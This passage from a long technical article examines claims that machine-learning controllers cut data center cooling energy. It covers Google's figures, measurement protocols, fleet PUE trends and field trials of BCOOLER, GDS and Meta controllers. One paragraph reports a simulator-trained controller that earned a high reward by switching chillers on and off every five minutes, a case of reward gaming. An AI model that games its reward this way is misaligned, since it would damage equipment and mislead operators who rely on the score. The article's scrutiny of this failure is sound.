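A fall from 40 percent to 30 percent looks like a step backwards, but the two results come from very different measurements.

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Cooling energy | kW/ton |
| Comparison | The same site with recommendations off | Performance before AI control |
| Published period | One day | Trailing twelve months |
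| Sites | One | Undisclosed |
| Operating range | The plant's operating limits | Deliberately narrower |

If the servers give off the same amount of heat, a 30 percent reduction in kW/ton is also a 30 percent reduction in cooling energy, provided that both measures count the same machines. Google has not said which machines it counted, which is a bigger problem than the difference in units.

The baseline matters more. It is unclear from the announcement whether "before AI control" means before Google used any machine learning for cooling, or when operators were already following recommendations. If it means the former, direct control saved less than the recommendations had on their test day, which would be unsurprising given the narrower range. If it means the latter, the 30 percent came on top of the earlier savings. A site that had already cut its cooling energy by 40 percent would then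 be using 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent, of the original amount, for a total reduction of 58 percent.

### What a sound test would need

Engineers have standard methods for this problem because many companies get paid according to the energy they save for a customer. The best known is the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol, or IPMVP, from the Efficiency Valuation Organization (EVO). EVO's *IPMVP Core Concepts*, in a draft for public review, explains that nobody can measure savings directly, because savings are energy that a building did not use. They have to be calculated:

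savings = baseline energy − measured energy ± adjustments

The baseline should come from the period immediately before the change and cover a full cycle, from the highest energy use to the lowest. Routine adjustments correct for things that always vary, such as weather, and non-routine adjustments correct for changes like a new chiller. The purpose of ASHRAE's Guideline 14 is to measure and verify savings reliably (ASHRAE, 2025), and it also uses measured data from before and after a project.

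Adjusting for weather and load can change the estimated savings a lot. Suppose a cooling plant averaged 600 kilowatts in the baseline year and 420 in the year after a new controller took over, a raw reduction of 30 percent. But the second year was cooler, and a model of the old plant predicts that the old rules would have used only 525 kilowatts under that year's weather and load. The controller's saving is then 105 kilowatts, or 20 percent of the predicted use.

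Guidance on savings claims from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL, 2019) suggests that a baseline model should explain more than 70 percent of the variation in energy use and have a typical error below 25 percent of average use. A model with daily errors near that limit can still be used to measure a saving of 12 percent if the errors are independent from day to day, because they then average out to little more than 1 percent over a year. An error that persists for a whole season does not average out in this way.

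Savings from a controller are easier to measure because engineers can switch it off and compare energy use. EVO calls this an on/off test and gives a change in control logic as an example. The on and off periods should be next to each other and long enough for the plant to settle. If conditions match, the results need no adjustment, but engineers may have to repeat the test in different seasons to cover the plant's normal range. Google's 2016 test took this form and could have met the standard if Evans and Gao had published results from enough days across the year.

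A good trial would randomly assign each day to either the controller or the ordinary rules. DeepMind and Google later tested BCOOLER in a similar way, by alternating days. The number of days matters because cooling energy varies for reasons that no model captures. If it still varies by 10 percent from day to day after adjustments, comparing one day of each kind gives a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. A measured saving of 40 percent would be clear evidence of some effect, but the true average could be anywhere from 12 to 68 percent. With 50 days of each kind, the margin shrinks to about 4 points.

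The trial should also count the days when the controller stops running. If a controller saves 30 percent while it is running, but the plant returns to rule-based control for a fifth of the time, the site saves about 24 percent overall. It is unclear whether Google's "AI performance" included such periods.

Finally, the meters have to cover everything the controller affects. Servers have their own fans, which speed up in warmer air, and their electricity counts as computing in PUE. Suppose a site with 10,000 kilowatts of computing and 1,200 of overhead raises its air temperature. The overhead falls by 100 kilowatts, but the server fans draw 200 more. PUE improves from 1.12 to 1.108 while total power rises from 11,200 to 11,300 kilowatts. Nothing suggests that Google's results had this flaw, and the caps on temperature would have limited the effect, but only a meter on the whole building can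 rule it out.

EVO also asks for full disclosure of the data, assumptions and analysis so that outsiders can check the result. Neither of Google's announcements mentions IPMVP or Guideline 14, and neither provides enough data for them to do so.

### What Google's fleet-wide PUE can confirm

Google publishes its average PUE every quarter, which offers a rough check on whether the savings spread beyond the test sites. These are the trailing twelve-month averages:

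| Period | Fleet-wide PUE |
|---|---|
| 2013 to third quarter of 2017 | 1.12 |
| Fourth quarter of 2017 to third quarter of 2019 | 1.11 |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 to end of 2023 | 1.10, with one quarter at 1.11 |
| 2024 | 1.09 to 1.10 |
| 2025 and early 2026 | 1.09 |

After the July 2016 announcement, Google's average PUE across its data centers stayed at 1.12 for five more quarters. If every site had cut its overhead by 15 percent by the end of 2016, the average would have fallen to about 1.10 within a year. Either most sites did not have the system yet, or it saved much less at those sites than on the test day.

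The first drop, to 1.11, came in the fourth quarter of 2017, just when direct control probably began, but the improvement had started earlier. The figures for the second and third quarters of 2017 were each already 0.01 lower than a year before. A 30 percent cut in cooling energy at every site would have lowered the average from 1.12 to about 1.11, which is consistent with the fourth-quarter drop. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, since the actual change behind a published drop of 0.01 could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02.

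Google's fleet also changed, from 13 listed campuses in mid-2016 to 35 in early 2026. Some of the new campuses are very efficient, such as Lancaster, Ohio, with a PUE of 1.04. Google includes only facilities above 5 megawatts in its average PUE, so sites can enter or leave the average as their load changes.

Tracking only the original 13 campuses avoids part of this problem. Their simple average PUE fell from 1.131 in mid-2016 to 1.117 at the end of 2018, an 11 percent reduction in overhead, and to 1.098 by early 2026. New buildings elsewhere can't account for the whole improvement. By the end of 2018, PUE had fallen at eight of the campuses, stayed the same at three and risen at two.

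An 11 percent reduction is about what one would expect if a learned controller had worked well at most of these sites, but it might also have happened without one. Four of the five biggest drops were in Singapore, Taiwan, Ireland and Chile, where PUE had been highest and ordinary improvements had the most room to lower it. Those campuses may also have been filling up with servers, which lowers PUE by itself. Google could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the date when each campus adopted the controller. Anyone could then check whether PUE fell more at campuses that had adopted it than at those that had not yet done so.

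A company can also improve its PUE by evaporating more water, without controlling its equipment any better. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a comparison of the twenty largest operators, notes that using more water on site often lowers PUE.

PUE also doesn't measure a company's total energy use. Google's data centers consumed 42 terawatt-hours in 2025, 38.4 percent more than the year before, according to S&P Global (2026), while the average PUE stayed at 1.09. At that PUE, overhead across the fleet was about 3.5 terawatt-hours. Eliminating all of it would offset only about 30 percent of that year's growth in consumption.

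### How people use the 40 percent figure now

Uptime Institute (2026) describes the 2016 result as still the best-known benchmark for AI in data center cooling and credits it with making the idea believable to the industry. By August 2018, MIT Technology Review was already describing savings of around 40 percent in Google's cooling systems generally, without the original qualifications that the figure was "up to" 40 percent and came from a single test site.

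AI Magazine (2025) restored "up to" but gave the 15 percent as an improvement in PUE, repeating Bloomberg's 2016 error. It also attributed the 40 percent to autonomous optimization, though that figure came from the recommendation system. The autonomous controller's figure was about 30 percent.

*The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a report by campaign groups critical of data center growth, examines prominent claims that AI benefits the climate. Only 26 percent of them cited published academic research, and 36 percent cited no evidence. Joshi counts company websites as a weaker form of evidence, and both of Google's cooling results come from company blog posts. The cooling results are still better supported than many such claims, because they describe measurements of working equipment. By contrast, Joshi traced Google's claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent to a consulting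 firm's blog post, which based the number on the firm's experience with clients.

Joshi also objects to using the benefits of older, specialized machine learning to justify the energy demand of generative AI, which produces text, images and video. The cooling controller is the older kind. A data center could use it whatever its servers were computing, so its savings are not an argument for building more generative AI.

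Uptime Institute warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve. The percentage is of limited use partly because the share of energy that goes to cooling varies widely between sites. At a building with a PUE of 1.5, where cooling makes up 80 percent of the overhead, a 10 percent cut in cooling energy would reduce total energy use by 2.7 percent. That is a larger reduction than Google would have gained from a 40 percent cut in cooling energy at a PUE of 1.12.

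## What did Google's published field tests of related controllers show?

Google and DeepMind have published two field tests of learned cooling controllers in enough detail for outsiders to judge them, though neither tested the autonomous controller from 2018. One controller, BCOOLER, has a core algorithm similar to the 2018 controller's but ran in commercial buildings. The other, from Lazic and colleagues, ran in a Google data center but used a different method and controlled fans and valves on the server floor. Both papers compare the learned controller with conventional control at the same site. Luo and colleagues also report at length what went wrong with BCOOLER, which Google's announcements never do for the data center systems.

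### Three months of alternating days

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER at a university, where one chiller plant cooled several campus buildings, and at a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test ran for three months, in a season when the weather was changing between warm and cool. BCOOLER and Trane's conventional rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so both ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also ran on each day of the week once every two weeks.

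The team discarded the first two hours after each handover. It sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the two controllers only within each band. The overall saving is the average difference across the bands, weighted by the time spent in each. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13 percent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* assigns the 9 percent to the university, based on the order in which the BCOOLER paper introduces the sites. The survey treats the results as two live experiments, not as evidence of a broad and lasting rollout.

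The paper includes no margin of error. If daily energy use still varied by 10 percent after the adjustment for weather and load, 45 days under each controller would leave a margin of about 4 percentage points. The savings at both sites would then be clearly above zero, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether the team averaged percentages or kilowatts. Suppose a plant draws 100 kilowatts in cool hours and saves 15 percent, and draws 300 kilowatts in an equal number of hot hours and saves 5 percent. The two percentages average 10, but the plant saves only 30 of every 400 kilowatts, or 7.5 percent. If the team averaged percentages, its figures overstate the energy saved in the same way.

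The example follows the pattern of BCOOLER's results at one site between 19 July and 1 November 2021. BCOOLER saved most in cool weather at low load and less in hot weather and at high load, though it still did better than the rules there. Luo and colleagues suggest that a controller has few choices left to improve on when the machines are close to full capacity. Servers run day and night, so a data center's savings would depend on how close its cooling plant usually runs to capacity.

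BCOOLER's cumulative savings grew during the test, much as the data center controller's did on Google's 2018 graph. Gamble and Gao attributed the data center controller's improvement to more data. Luo and colleagues list three possible reasons for BCOOLER's, without choosing between them: more data, software fixes during the test, and autumn weather that left more room for savings. The weather alone could have a large effect, even with the comparison by bands. If a controller that never improves saves 15 percent in cool hours and 5 percent in warm ones, its average savings still rise from 7 to 11 percent as the share of cool hours grows from 20 to 60 percent.

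BCOOLER stayed within its observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller. Some of the limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Luo and colleagues published these rates for only one site, and the rates don't show how far or for how long the plant exceeded a limit. The size and length of each violation would be more useful than the share of time, because a few minutes of slightly warm water can matter in a data hall, while an hour of it in a shopping center makes people uncomfortable at worst.

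### How good were the rules that BCOOLER beat?

A learned controller can look impressive because the rules it replaces are poor. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) makes this criticism of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). The study simulated four small cooling problems based on an office building in Brisbane and compared learned controllers with carefully tuned rules. In one problem, where the building could be cooled early while electricity was cheap, a hand-tuned rule achieved a 12.0 percent reduction and the learned controller achieved 5.6 percent. The study recommends reporting the gap between the best rule and a near-perfect solution, because that gap limits how much a learned controller can improve on the rule.

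BCOOLER's baseline was better than most because the team tuned Trane's rules while preparing the buildings for the experiment. Luo and colleagues therefore expect BCOOLER to save more in an average plant. But the tuned rules were not necessarily the best possible. For example, they held the cooling tower setpoint constant, while BCOOLER varied it. A simple rule that adjusted the setpoint for humidity and load might have achieved part of the 9 or 13 percent savings without neural networks, but we can't tell from the test how much.

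BCOOLER's savings are in line with those from other careful field tests. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on tests in real buildings and judged that 71 percent of the tests had designs that could give unreliable estimates. In the remaining tests, the average cost saving in commercial buildings was 13 percent, with longer tests given more weight. Cost savings can differ from energy savings because electricity prices vary by the hour, but the similarity makes BCOOLER's results more believable.

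Only 13 of the 104 papers gave the costs of installing and running such a system or discussed the difficulties. Luo and colleagues don't give costs, but they describe so much work by engineers at each building that labor must have been a large part of the cost. They conclude that no off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm would have worked without major changes.

### Networks that ignored the controls

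BCOOLER's first networks learned from less than a year of data collected under Trane's rules, which hardly varied many of the settings. As a result, the networks' predictions often did not depend on those settings. The usual error score did not reveal this because it only compares predictions with what happened under the rules.

The team therefore wrote tests of how the plant should respond to a change in one setting. Cooling experts told them, for instance, that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy, and the historical records showed roughly how much. One test starts from a moment when the chillers had a setpoint of 42°F (5.6°C). It raises or lowers that number by half a degree, keeps all the other inputs the same, and compares the network's predicted change in energy with the expected one. For each relationship, the score is the average of

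|predicted change − expected change| ÷ typical size of the effect

and the team averaged these scores over a few dozen relationships to get a single number for each model. The division stops effects that happen to have large units from dominating the total.

The early networks failed such tests completely. Their predictions did not change when an engineer removed a chiller. The team first tried cutting the readings from 176 to 50 and splitting the network into parts, each with only the inputs relevant to its own predictions. For example, predicting water flow might require little more than the flow setpoint and a few readings from around the pump. These changes sometimes made the ordinary error score worse, but the team accepted that because the networks' predictions now responded better to the settings.

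Even then, the networks could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although those pumps draw a lot of power. They learned it only when the team stopped using the records from Trane's rules and trained them only on data from BCOOLER's operation. Dropping those records left little training data. A controller that acts every five minutes produces 288 examples a day, so running on alternating days it collects only about 2,000 in two weeks. The building managers expected it to perform as well as Trane's rules within a few weeks.

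The response tests are among the most useful parts of the paper for anyone validating a similar system, but they cover only effects that engineers already understood and could estimate from the old records. A network could pass all of them and still be wrong about unusual combinations of settings, which a controller that searches for savings will try. The tests also can't show how much each remedy contributed to the final result. To measure this, the team would have had to compare two versions side by side until both had run under similar conditions, and three months was too short.

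### Turning a manager's knowledge into 83 limits

Before BCOOLER could control anything, its developers, Trane and the building managers had to agree on 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. One of the limits on a temperature t was

t ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁) ÷ (h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

Luo and colleagues say only that the other symbols are a mix of measurements and values the managers chose. The formula appears to set a limit that varies with the weather. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the managers want water at 50°F when it is 50°F outside and at 44°F when it is 80°F outside. On a 65°F day, the formula gives 47°F plus three degrees of slack, so the limit is 50°F unless the fixed ceiling h₃ is lower.

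BCOOLER searched through a list of candidate actions, whereas in many reinforcement learning systems a network outputs an action directly. Luo and colleagues chose search partly because they thought it would be too difficult to train a network whose outputs satisfied all the constraints at once.

Some constraints conflicted because the values the managers had picked interacted in complex ways. The team discovered this when BCOOLER produced no command. The plant then went back to Trane's rules, so the failure was safe, but the plant loses savings until someone finds such a conflict.

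Bad data also caused problems. The team found missing readings, physically implausible values, sensors stuck on one number, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. A unit mismatch could disable a limit. If a constraint was set at 45 degrees Fahrenheit but the sensor reported Celsius, the water would have to reach 113°F before the constraint had any effect. Automatic checks caught many of the problems during operation, but engineers found others only by watching closely. A checklist from the first building made the work at the second much faster, which suggests that some of this work would take less time with experience.

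### A 47°F setpoint for a 45°F limit

BCOOLER's response to a drifting chiller sensor is the clearest example of a clever adaptation that also made it more fragile. The sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so a setpoint of 45°F delivered water at 43°F. BCOOLER learned to set 47°F instead, which delivered water at 45°F, exactly at the limit.

Raising the chilled water from 43°F to 45°F reduces the chiller's theoretical minimum work by about 5 percent if the water from the cooling towers is at 85°F (29.4°C). A technician could have given the conventional rules the same benefit by recalibrating the sensor, so part of BCOOLER's advantage may have come from compensating for overdue maintenance. Luo and colleagues don't estimate how much, and they say the behavior occurred in certain instances.

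The team detected this kind of drift by looking at times when only one chiller was running. Its outlet temperature should then match the supply pipe's, apart from small differences due to the sensors' positions. The readings didn't match, and at one point they jumped because someone had calibrated the chillers' sensors.

After a jump like that, BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint would deliver water two degrees above the limit until the networks adapted. The networks were retrained every day on all the data collected so far. After a month, that was around 10,000 examples, so another day of control would add less than 3 percent. Unless the networks could detect the change from the current readings, the old offset would continue to affect their predictions for some time. The exit rules could return the plant to conventional control if the water became too warm, but BCOOLER might repeat the error when it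 resumed control.

Part of the solution is for technicians to tell the people responsible for the networks before recalibrating a sensor, so that those people can correct or remove the old readings. Technicians would also need to tell them before cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger, which makes the chiller suddenly more efficient. Conventional rules need less of this coordination because they don't learn from faulty readings.

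### The simulator that came later

Many of these problems would have been easier to find in a simulator, but Luo and colleagues had none that reproduced their plants accurately, so the real buildings were their only source of data. They could not try two versions of BCOOLER in identical weather, or see how it would respond to a failed pump during a heat wave.

Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, described a simulator for this purpose the year after the 2021 test. Several of them had also worked on BCOOLER. Their simulator uses equations for the chillers, towers and pumps, and commercial software called COMSOL to calculate how water and heat move through the pipes between them. The equation for a cooling tower, for example, has the form

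water out = water in − f × (water in − wet-bulb temperature)

where f is a fraction that depends on the speeds of the pumps and fans. If water arrives at 30°C, the wet-bulb temperature is 20°C and f is 0.6, the water leaves at 24°C. Other equations make fan and pump power rise with the cube of speed. Engineers set the constants by fitting them to measurements.

The team checked the equations against records from a large commercial cooling facility in the United States. Calculated chiller power rose and fell with measured power, though Chervonyi and colleagues write that a precise match requires tuning four constants. The equations for fan power, pump power and water flow also agreed well with the records.

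The checks on the complete simulator were much looser. Simulated temperatures fell when the team switched on more chillers or towers, and the chillers used more power when the team raised the outdoor temperature. These checks would expose a serious mistake in the software, but a simulator could pass them and still be wrong by several degrees.

A more demanding check was whether the simulation reproduced the point at which two chillers become more efficient than one. Chervonyi and colleagues report a "quantitative match" with real data, but they plotted the simulated results against outdoor temperature and the real ones against building load, using temperature as a proxy for load. The comparison shows that both have a crossover, as cooling experts would expect, but it can't show that the simulated crossover comes at the right load.

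By contrast, Goldfeder and Sipple (2023) quantify the accuracy of another Google simulator in *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control*. After calibration with data from a two-story building with 127 devices, the simulator's temperatures drifted from the real ones by just over half a degree in six hours. An engineer can use this figure to decide which tests the simulator is good enough for. For example, an error of half a degree matters a great deal if a controller is supposed to stay one degree below a limit.

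Chervonyi and colleagues call their checks of the simulator's fidelity incomplete and leave the step from simulation to a real plant for future work. They did not release the code. The simulator took about 10 seconds to simulate five minutes, or about 12 days to simulate a year. They tried three learning algorithms on four simple tasks, and only one algorithm solved all four. The easiest task had no temperature limits, so the best answer was to run no chillers at all. They also defined a task with every setting of the plant under control, but reported no results for it.

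*Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) used the same simulator and called it "high-fidelity," a stronger claim than the published checks support. The experiment still shows why a simulator can be valuable. The researchers rewarded the software for using little energy, keeping the temperature in range and sharing the work evenly between two chillers. One version earned a high reward by switching chillers on and off every five minutes, which evened out the work but would have damaged real machines. It scored higher than a version that ran each chiller for hours at a time and used 10 percent less energy. BCOOLER could not have done this, because its constraints allowed a chiller to switch only once every two hours. But engineers had to think of that constraint beforehand, and a simulator lets them discover a missing one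 without wearing out a chiller.

### Fans and valves on a Google server floor

The second field test took place in a large Google data center. Lazic and colleagues wanted a controller that could learn to run a server floor within hours, starting with almost no knowledge of it. Conventional control typically takes weeks to set up on a new floor.

For three hours, the controller experimented. Every 30 seconds, it moved each fan speed and valve opening up or down by a random amount. Two limits kept the experiment cautious: each setting had to stay within a range based on past operation, and it could change only so much in one step. The controller then fitted a linear model to the results:

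next readings = A × recent readings + B × recent settings + C × outside influences

The outside influences are the servers' power use and the temperature of the water arriving at the air handlers. "Recent" means the last five steps, or two and a half minutes. A, B and C are tables of weights. With many dozens of air handlers, full tables would have had far too many weights to learn in three hours, so the team used the floor's regular layout to reduce the number. They let each reading depend only on nearby equipment and used the same weights for similar positions.

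Air and heat don't really behave in straight lines, but the approximation was good enough near normal operating conditions. Every 30 seconds, the controller used the model to look for the settings with the lowest total of

Σ q × (reading − target)² + Σ r × (setting − minimum setting)²

The first sum penalizes missing the temperature and air pressure targets, and the second penalizes heavy use of fans and water. The numbers q and r set the balance between the two sums.

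The team also tested two models trained on other data, running each for about a day. One was trained on three hours in which the controller always took the action it currently predicted to be best, without random experiments. The other was trained on a week of ordinary records, 56 times as much data. During that week, the conventional PID controllers had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water, so a model could learn that offset instead of the valve's effect. BCOOLER's networks had much the same problem with Trane's rules.

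When temperature and pressure were close to their targets, the average cost was 110 for the model trained on random exploration, 118 for the one trained on ordinary records and 140 for the one trained without random experiments. These costs are in the units of the formula above, not money. The advantage over ordinary records is less certain, because the two costs were almost equal, at 115.9 and 116.6, before the team selected the on-target periods. But the model trained on ordinary records missed its targets more often, so the two models didn't deliver the same quality of cooling.

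### When conventional control was cheaper

Lazic and colleagues ran the learned controller for one day with the same kind of temperature target and compared the results with a week of conventional PID control. They again used only the data close to the targets, about 74 percent of the total, and grouped it by the temperature of the incoming water and by server load as a share of the maximum.

| Incoming water | Server load | Conventional cost | Learned controller's cost | Difference |
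|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
| Up to 20.5°C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |
| All | All | 142.2 | 116.7 | −18% |

With cool water and lightly loaded servers, conventional control was cheaper. The learned controller's advantage came almost entirely from periods of high load, the opposite of what happened with BCOOLER. The difference in equipment probably explains this. On a server floor, PID controllers that operate independently can leave one fan running at full speed next to another that does little. Because of the cube law, this wastes the most power when the fans have to work hard, and coordinating them can reduce the waste. In a chiller plant at high load, most of the machines have to run hard whatever the controller does. A savings figure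 from one part of a cooling system therefore may not apply to another.

The learned controller's average cost was 94 percent of the conventional controller's, a much smaller saving than 18 percent. The formula behind the 18 percent figure squares the settings, but electricity and water bills aren't proportional to those squares. A second version, which controlled the temperature in the cold aisle directly instead of the temperature of the air leaving each unit, cost 90.7 percent of the baseline. Lazic and colleagues therefore estimate a potential saving of about 9 percent. They attribute it partly to coordinating the air handlers and partly to holding temperature and pressure slightly higher. Operators could get some of the saving from higher temperature and pressure by raising the targets of their existing controllers, if those controllers were steady enough to stay within the limits.

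The 9 percent applies to the cost of cooling the server floor, not the whole data center. It also rests on very little data, and one day can't cover different seasons, a failed air handler or slow sensor drift. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that a precise figure would require longer experiments. A difference in the mix of conditions explains only a small part of the gap, since the learned controller's cost by the formula is still about 16 percent lower when the four rows are weighted equally for both controllers. The conventional controllers kept closer to their temperature target, although they ran at a higher air pressure.

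### What the reviewers asked

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the paper by Lazic and colleagues in 2018 and made its three reviews public. The reviewers liked that it reported an experiment in a working data center, which is rare. Two of them noted that the contribution was mainly the application, since the methods already existed. One wanted a comparison with DeepMind's earlier system, or at least an explanation of why that was impossible. The two systems control different equipment, so comparing them directly would make little sense. But a test with both running would have been informative, because the cooling plant's controller can change the water temperature that Lazic and colleagues had to treat as an outside influence.

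Another reviewer asked whether the comparison was fair, because the incoming water was warmer in some test runs than in others. The model without random experiments had the warmest water. However, it was still the most expensive within every temperature band, which partly answers the objection.

The same reviewer asked how often sensors failed, and whether the team had monitored temperatures at critical points during the random exploration or had only limited the size of each step. The controller used the median of each local group of sensors, so one broken sensor would have little effect, but the published paper gives no failure rates. It describes limits on the fans and valves during exploration but does not mention a temperature at which the experiment would stop. Limits on commands can't guarantee a safe temperature if the servers' load jumps or an air handler breaks down during the three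 hours. Google may have had a temperature cutoff, since the floor was full of working servers, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know what it was.

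## Have other operators tested learned cooling controllers in live data centers?

Several operators have, but few have published measurements. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of data center control, including the scheduling of computing work. Eighteen had only simulation results, and five had reached physical hardware or a production facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate.

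Two trials of learned controllers outside Google have enough published detail to compare. The table also includes an older, non-learning system because a US national laboratory measured it.

| | GDS, China | Meta | Digital Realty, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Fans and water valves of up to 11 air handlers per room | Flow of outside air into the building | Fans of 72 air handlers |
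| Learned from | Plant records | A simulator | Nothing, it used a feedback rule |
| Length | Over 2,000 hours in 2024 | A pilot of several years, from 2021 | Two hours on and two hours off, in 2012 |
| Baseline | PID control | The building system's own setpoint | Fans at full speed |
| Reported saving | 14–21% of air handler energy | 20% of supply fan energy, 4% of water | 37% of fan power |
| Who measured | University researchers and the operator | Meta | The laboratory, with a co-author from the vendor |

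### Two server rooms in China

The most detailed account is by Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their controller ran air handlers in two rooms of a large commercial data center, which held the servers of a video-sharing website. Some of the authors worked for the data center company GDS, which also helped fund the research.

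The team trained the controller on 20 months of records from one room and 15 months from the other. As in BCOOLER's data, conventional control had hardly varied the settings. The researchers made up for this by building physical knowledge into the neural network. They specified which sensors were near which air handlers, and penalized the network if its predictions forward and backward in time were inconsistent, since the laws of physics work the same way in both directions. Training also discouraged commands far from those in the records.

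Before the controller could act, the team ran tests on recorded data and "open-loop inspections", which presumably means looking at its proposed commands without carrying them out. GDS then let it control four air handlers in each room, later six, and finally all of them. Until that last stage, the other units stayed under PID control.

The reported savings of 14 to 21 percent cover only the air handlers, not the chillers, pumps and towers that supply their cold water. In the first room, the air handlers' electricity use fell from 4.32 to 3.40 percent of the servers' use once the controller ran every unit. In the second, it fell from 6.04 to 4.85 percent. The controller therefore saved about 1 percent of server energy, or roughly 5 kilowatts in one room and 7 in the other. If all the site's cooling equipment used 20 percent as much electricity as the servers, total cooling energy would fall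 by only about 5 percent.

The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could have moved some of the work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked the speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water around two switchovers and found no noticeable change. This is reassuring, but they did not publish the chillers' power use. If the plant served many rooms, a little extra demand from one room might not have shown up in those readings.

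The highest savings, 20 and 21 percent, are the least certain. They come from runs in late October and November but appear to be measured against two days of PID control in May. Comparisons within the same week in May, with only four units per room under the new controller, gave 14 to 18 percent. Energy use also dropped when the controller took over in autumn, so it probably saved energy then too, but the amount is harder to judge.

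The team also ran the learned controller on four units for 14 days in June, then switched them to PID control for the next 14. The air handlers used less energy under the learned controller at every level of server load, and the difference was greatest at high load. Lazic and colleagues had found the same pattern on a Google server floor.

### How the Chinese controller handled safety

Zhan and colleagues report no violations of the rooms' 25°C limit for the cold aisle. However, the limit was not a hard constraint. During training, each cold-aisle sensor added a penalty proportional to

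ln(1 + e^(temperature − limit))

With temperatures in degrees Celsius, the formula gives 0.31 for a reading one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 one degree above it. The controller therefore learned to balance heat against electricity use, whereas BCOOLER discarded any action it predicted would break a limit. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not ensure safety in some special conditions.

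This controller also replaced the fast PID loops, writing fan speeds and valve openings directly to the air handlers, whereas Google's 2018 system gave such loops setpoints. The team smoothed its commands by averaging each one with the previous four. If the fans were steady at 60 percent and the controller's output jumped to 100 and stayed there, the commands would be 68, 76, 84, 92 and 100, at five-minute intervals. That 20-minute delay is harmless in normal operation but too long if a neighboring unit fails. The paper doesn't describe an automatic return to PID control or any emergency protections in the air handlers, though they may have had some.

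Because GDS would not tolerate overheating, the researchers compared their controller with other methods on a small test installation with 22 servers, where they set a stricter limit of 22°C. Two of the other learned controllers saved energy but let the cold aisle get too warm. One of them normally learns by interacting with a simulator, but the team trained it on fixed records, so the test does not show how well it would do with its intended training.

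### Meta's simulator-trained controller

Most of Meta's data centers cool their servers with outside air, adding moisture when the air is too hot or dry. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a learned controller began setting the supply airflow at one of the company's data center regions in 2021. Conventional controls still kept temperature within a fixed range of 65–85°F (18–30°C) and humidity within a fixed range of 13–80 percent.

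Meta trained the controller in a simulator that calculates heat flows from the building's geometry, materials and equipment. The software took starting situations from historical records, tried different airflow settings for each one in the simulator, kept those with the best results, and trained a neural network to choose similar settings.

Over the following years, the pilot used 20 percent less supply fan energy and 4 percent less water on average. If fan power rises with the cube of airflow, a 20 percent saving requires only about 7 percent less air. Meta does not give the fans' share of the site's total energy, so the percentage saved across the whole site is unknown.

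For one week, Meta plotted the controller's airflow setpoint alongside the one the building management system would have chosen. Comparing the two at the same moment largely removes differences in weather and server load. But the old system's setpoint depended on cold-aisle temperature and air pressure, which the new controller was changing, so it may differ from what the old system would have chosen if it had been controlling the cooling. Meta also writes that airflow savings "can easily be converted" into energy savings, which suggests that it calculated the 20 percent instead of metering it.

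Meta reports that temperatures never went out of specification, though it's unclear whether this refers to the whole pilot or only to the period in its temperature graph. By September 2024, the company had begun extending the controller to other existing data centers. It does not describe a fallback or what staff would do if the controller went wrong.

### Is it better to learn from a simulator or from plant records?

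A simulator allows mistakes that would be unacceptable in a working building. Meta (2022) explained that a single miscalculation during an experiment in a live data center could cause problems such as a loss of power. Operators can also use a simulator to train a controller for a new building that has no records yet.

But a controller trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors. Su and colleagues warn that a controller that satisfies every constraint in theory may still break some in practice, partly because models differ from the real system. Zhan and colleagues go further and argue that these differences make simulator-trained controllers "hardly deployable" in real data centers. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, although its task was much easier. Meta's controller set the supply airflow, while the one in China set 22 fan speeds and valve openings in its larger room.

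A controller trained on plant records doesn't need a physical model, and the records reflect how the building actually behaves. But they include few examples of unusual weather and settings. Zhan and colleagues kept their controller close to recorded actions, which reduces the risk of mistakes in those conditions but gives up some potential savings.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) combines the two approaches. The researchers used records from a test installation to build and check models of its air temperature and humidity, then trained a controller on those models before connecting it to the real equipment. They had ruled out training on the live system because it could be slow and overheat the servers. A simulator built this way needs fewer resources than a full physical model, but its accuracy in rare conditions depends on how well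 the records cover them.

These trials do not show which approach saves more energy or is safer. Finding out would require testing both kinds of controller in the same building against the same baseline. Meta would also have to publish how far its simulator's predictions were from measured temperatures.

### Phaidra and other vendors

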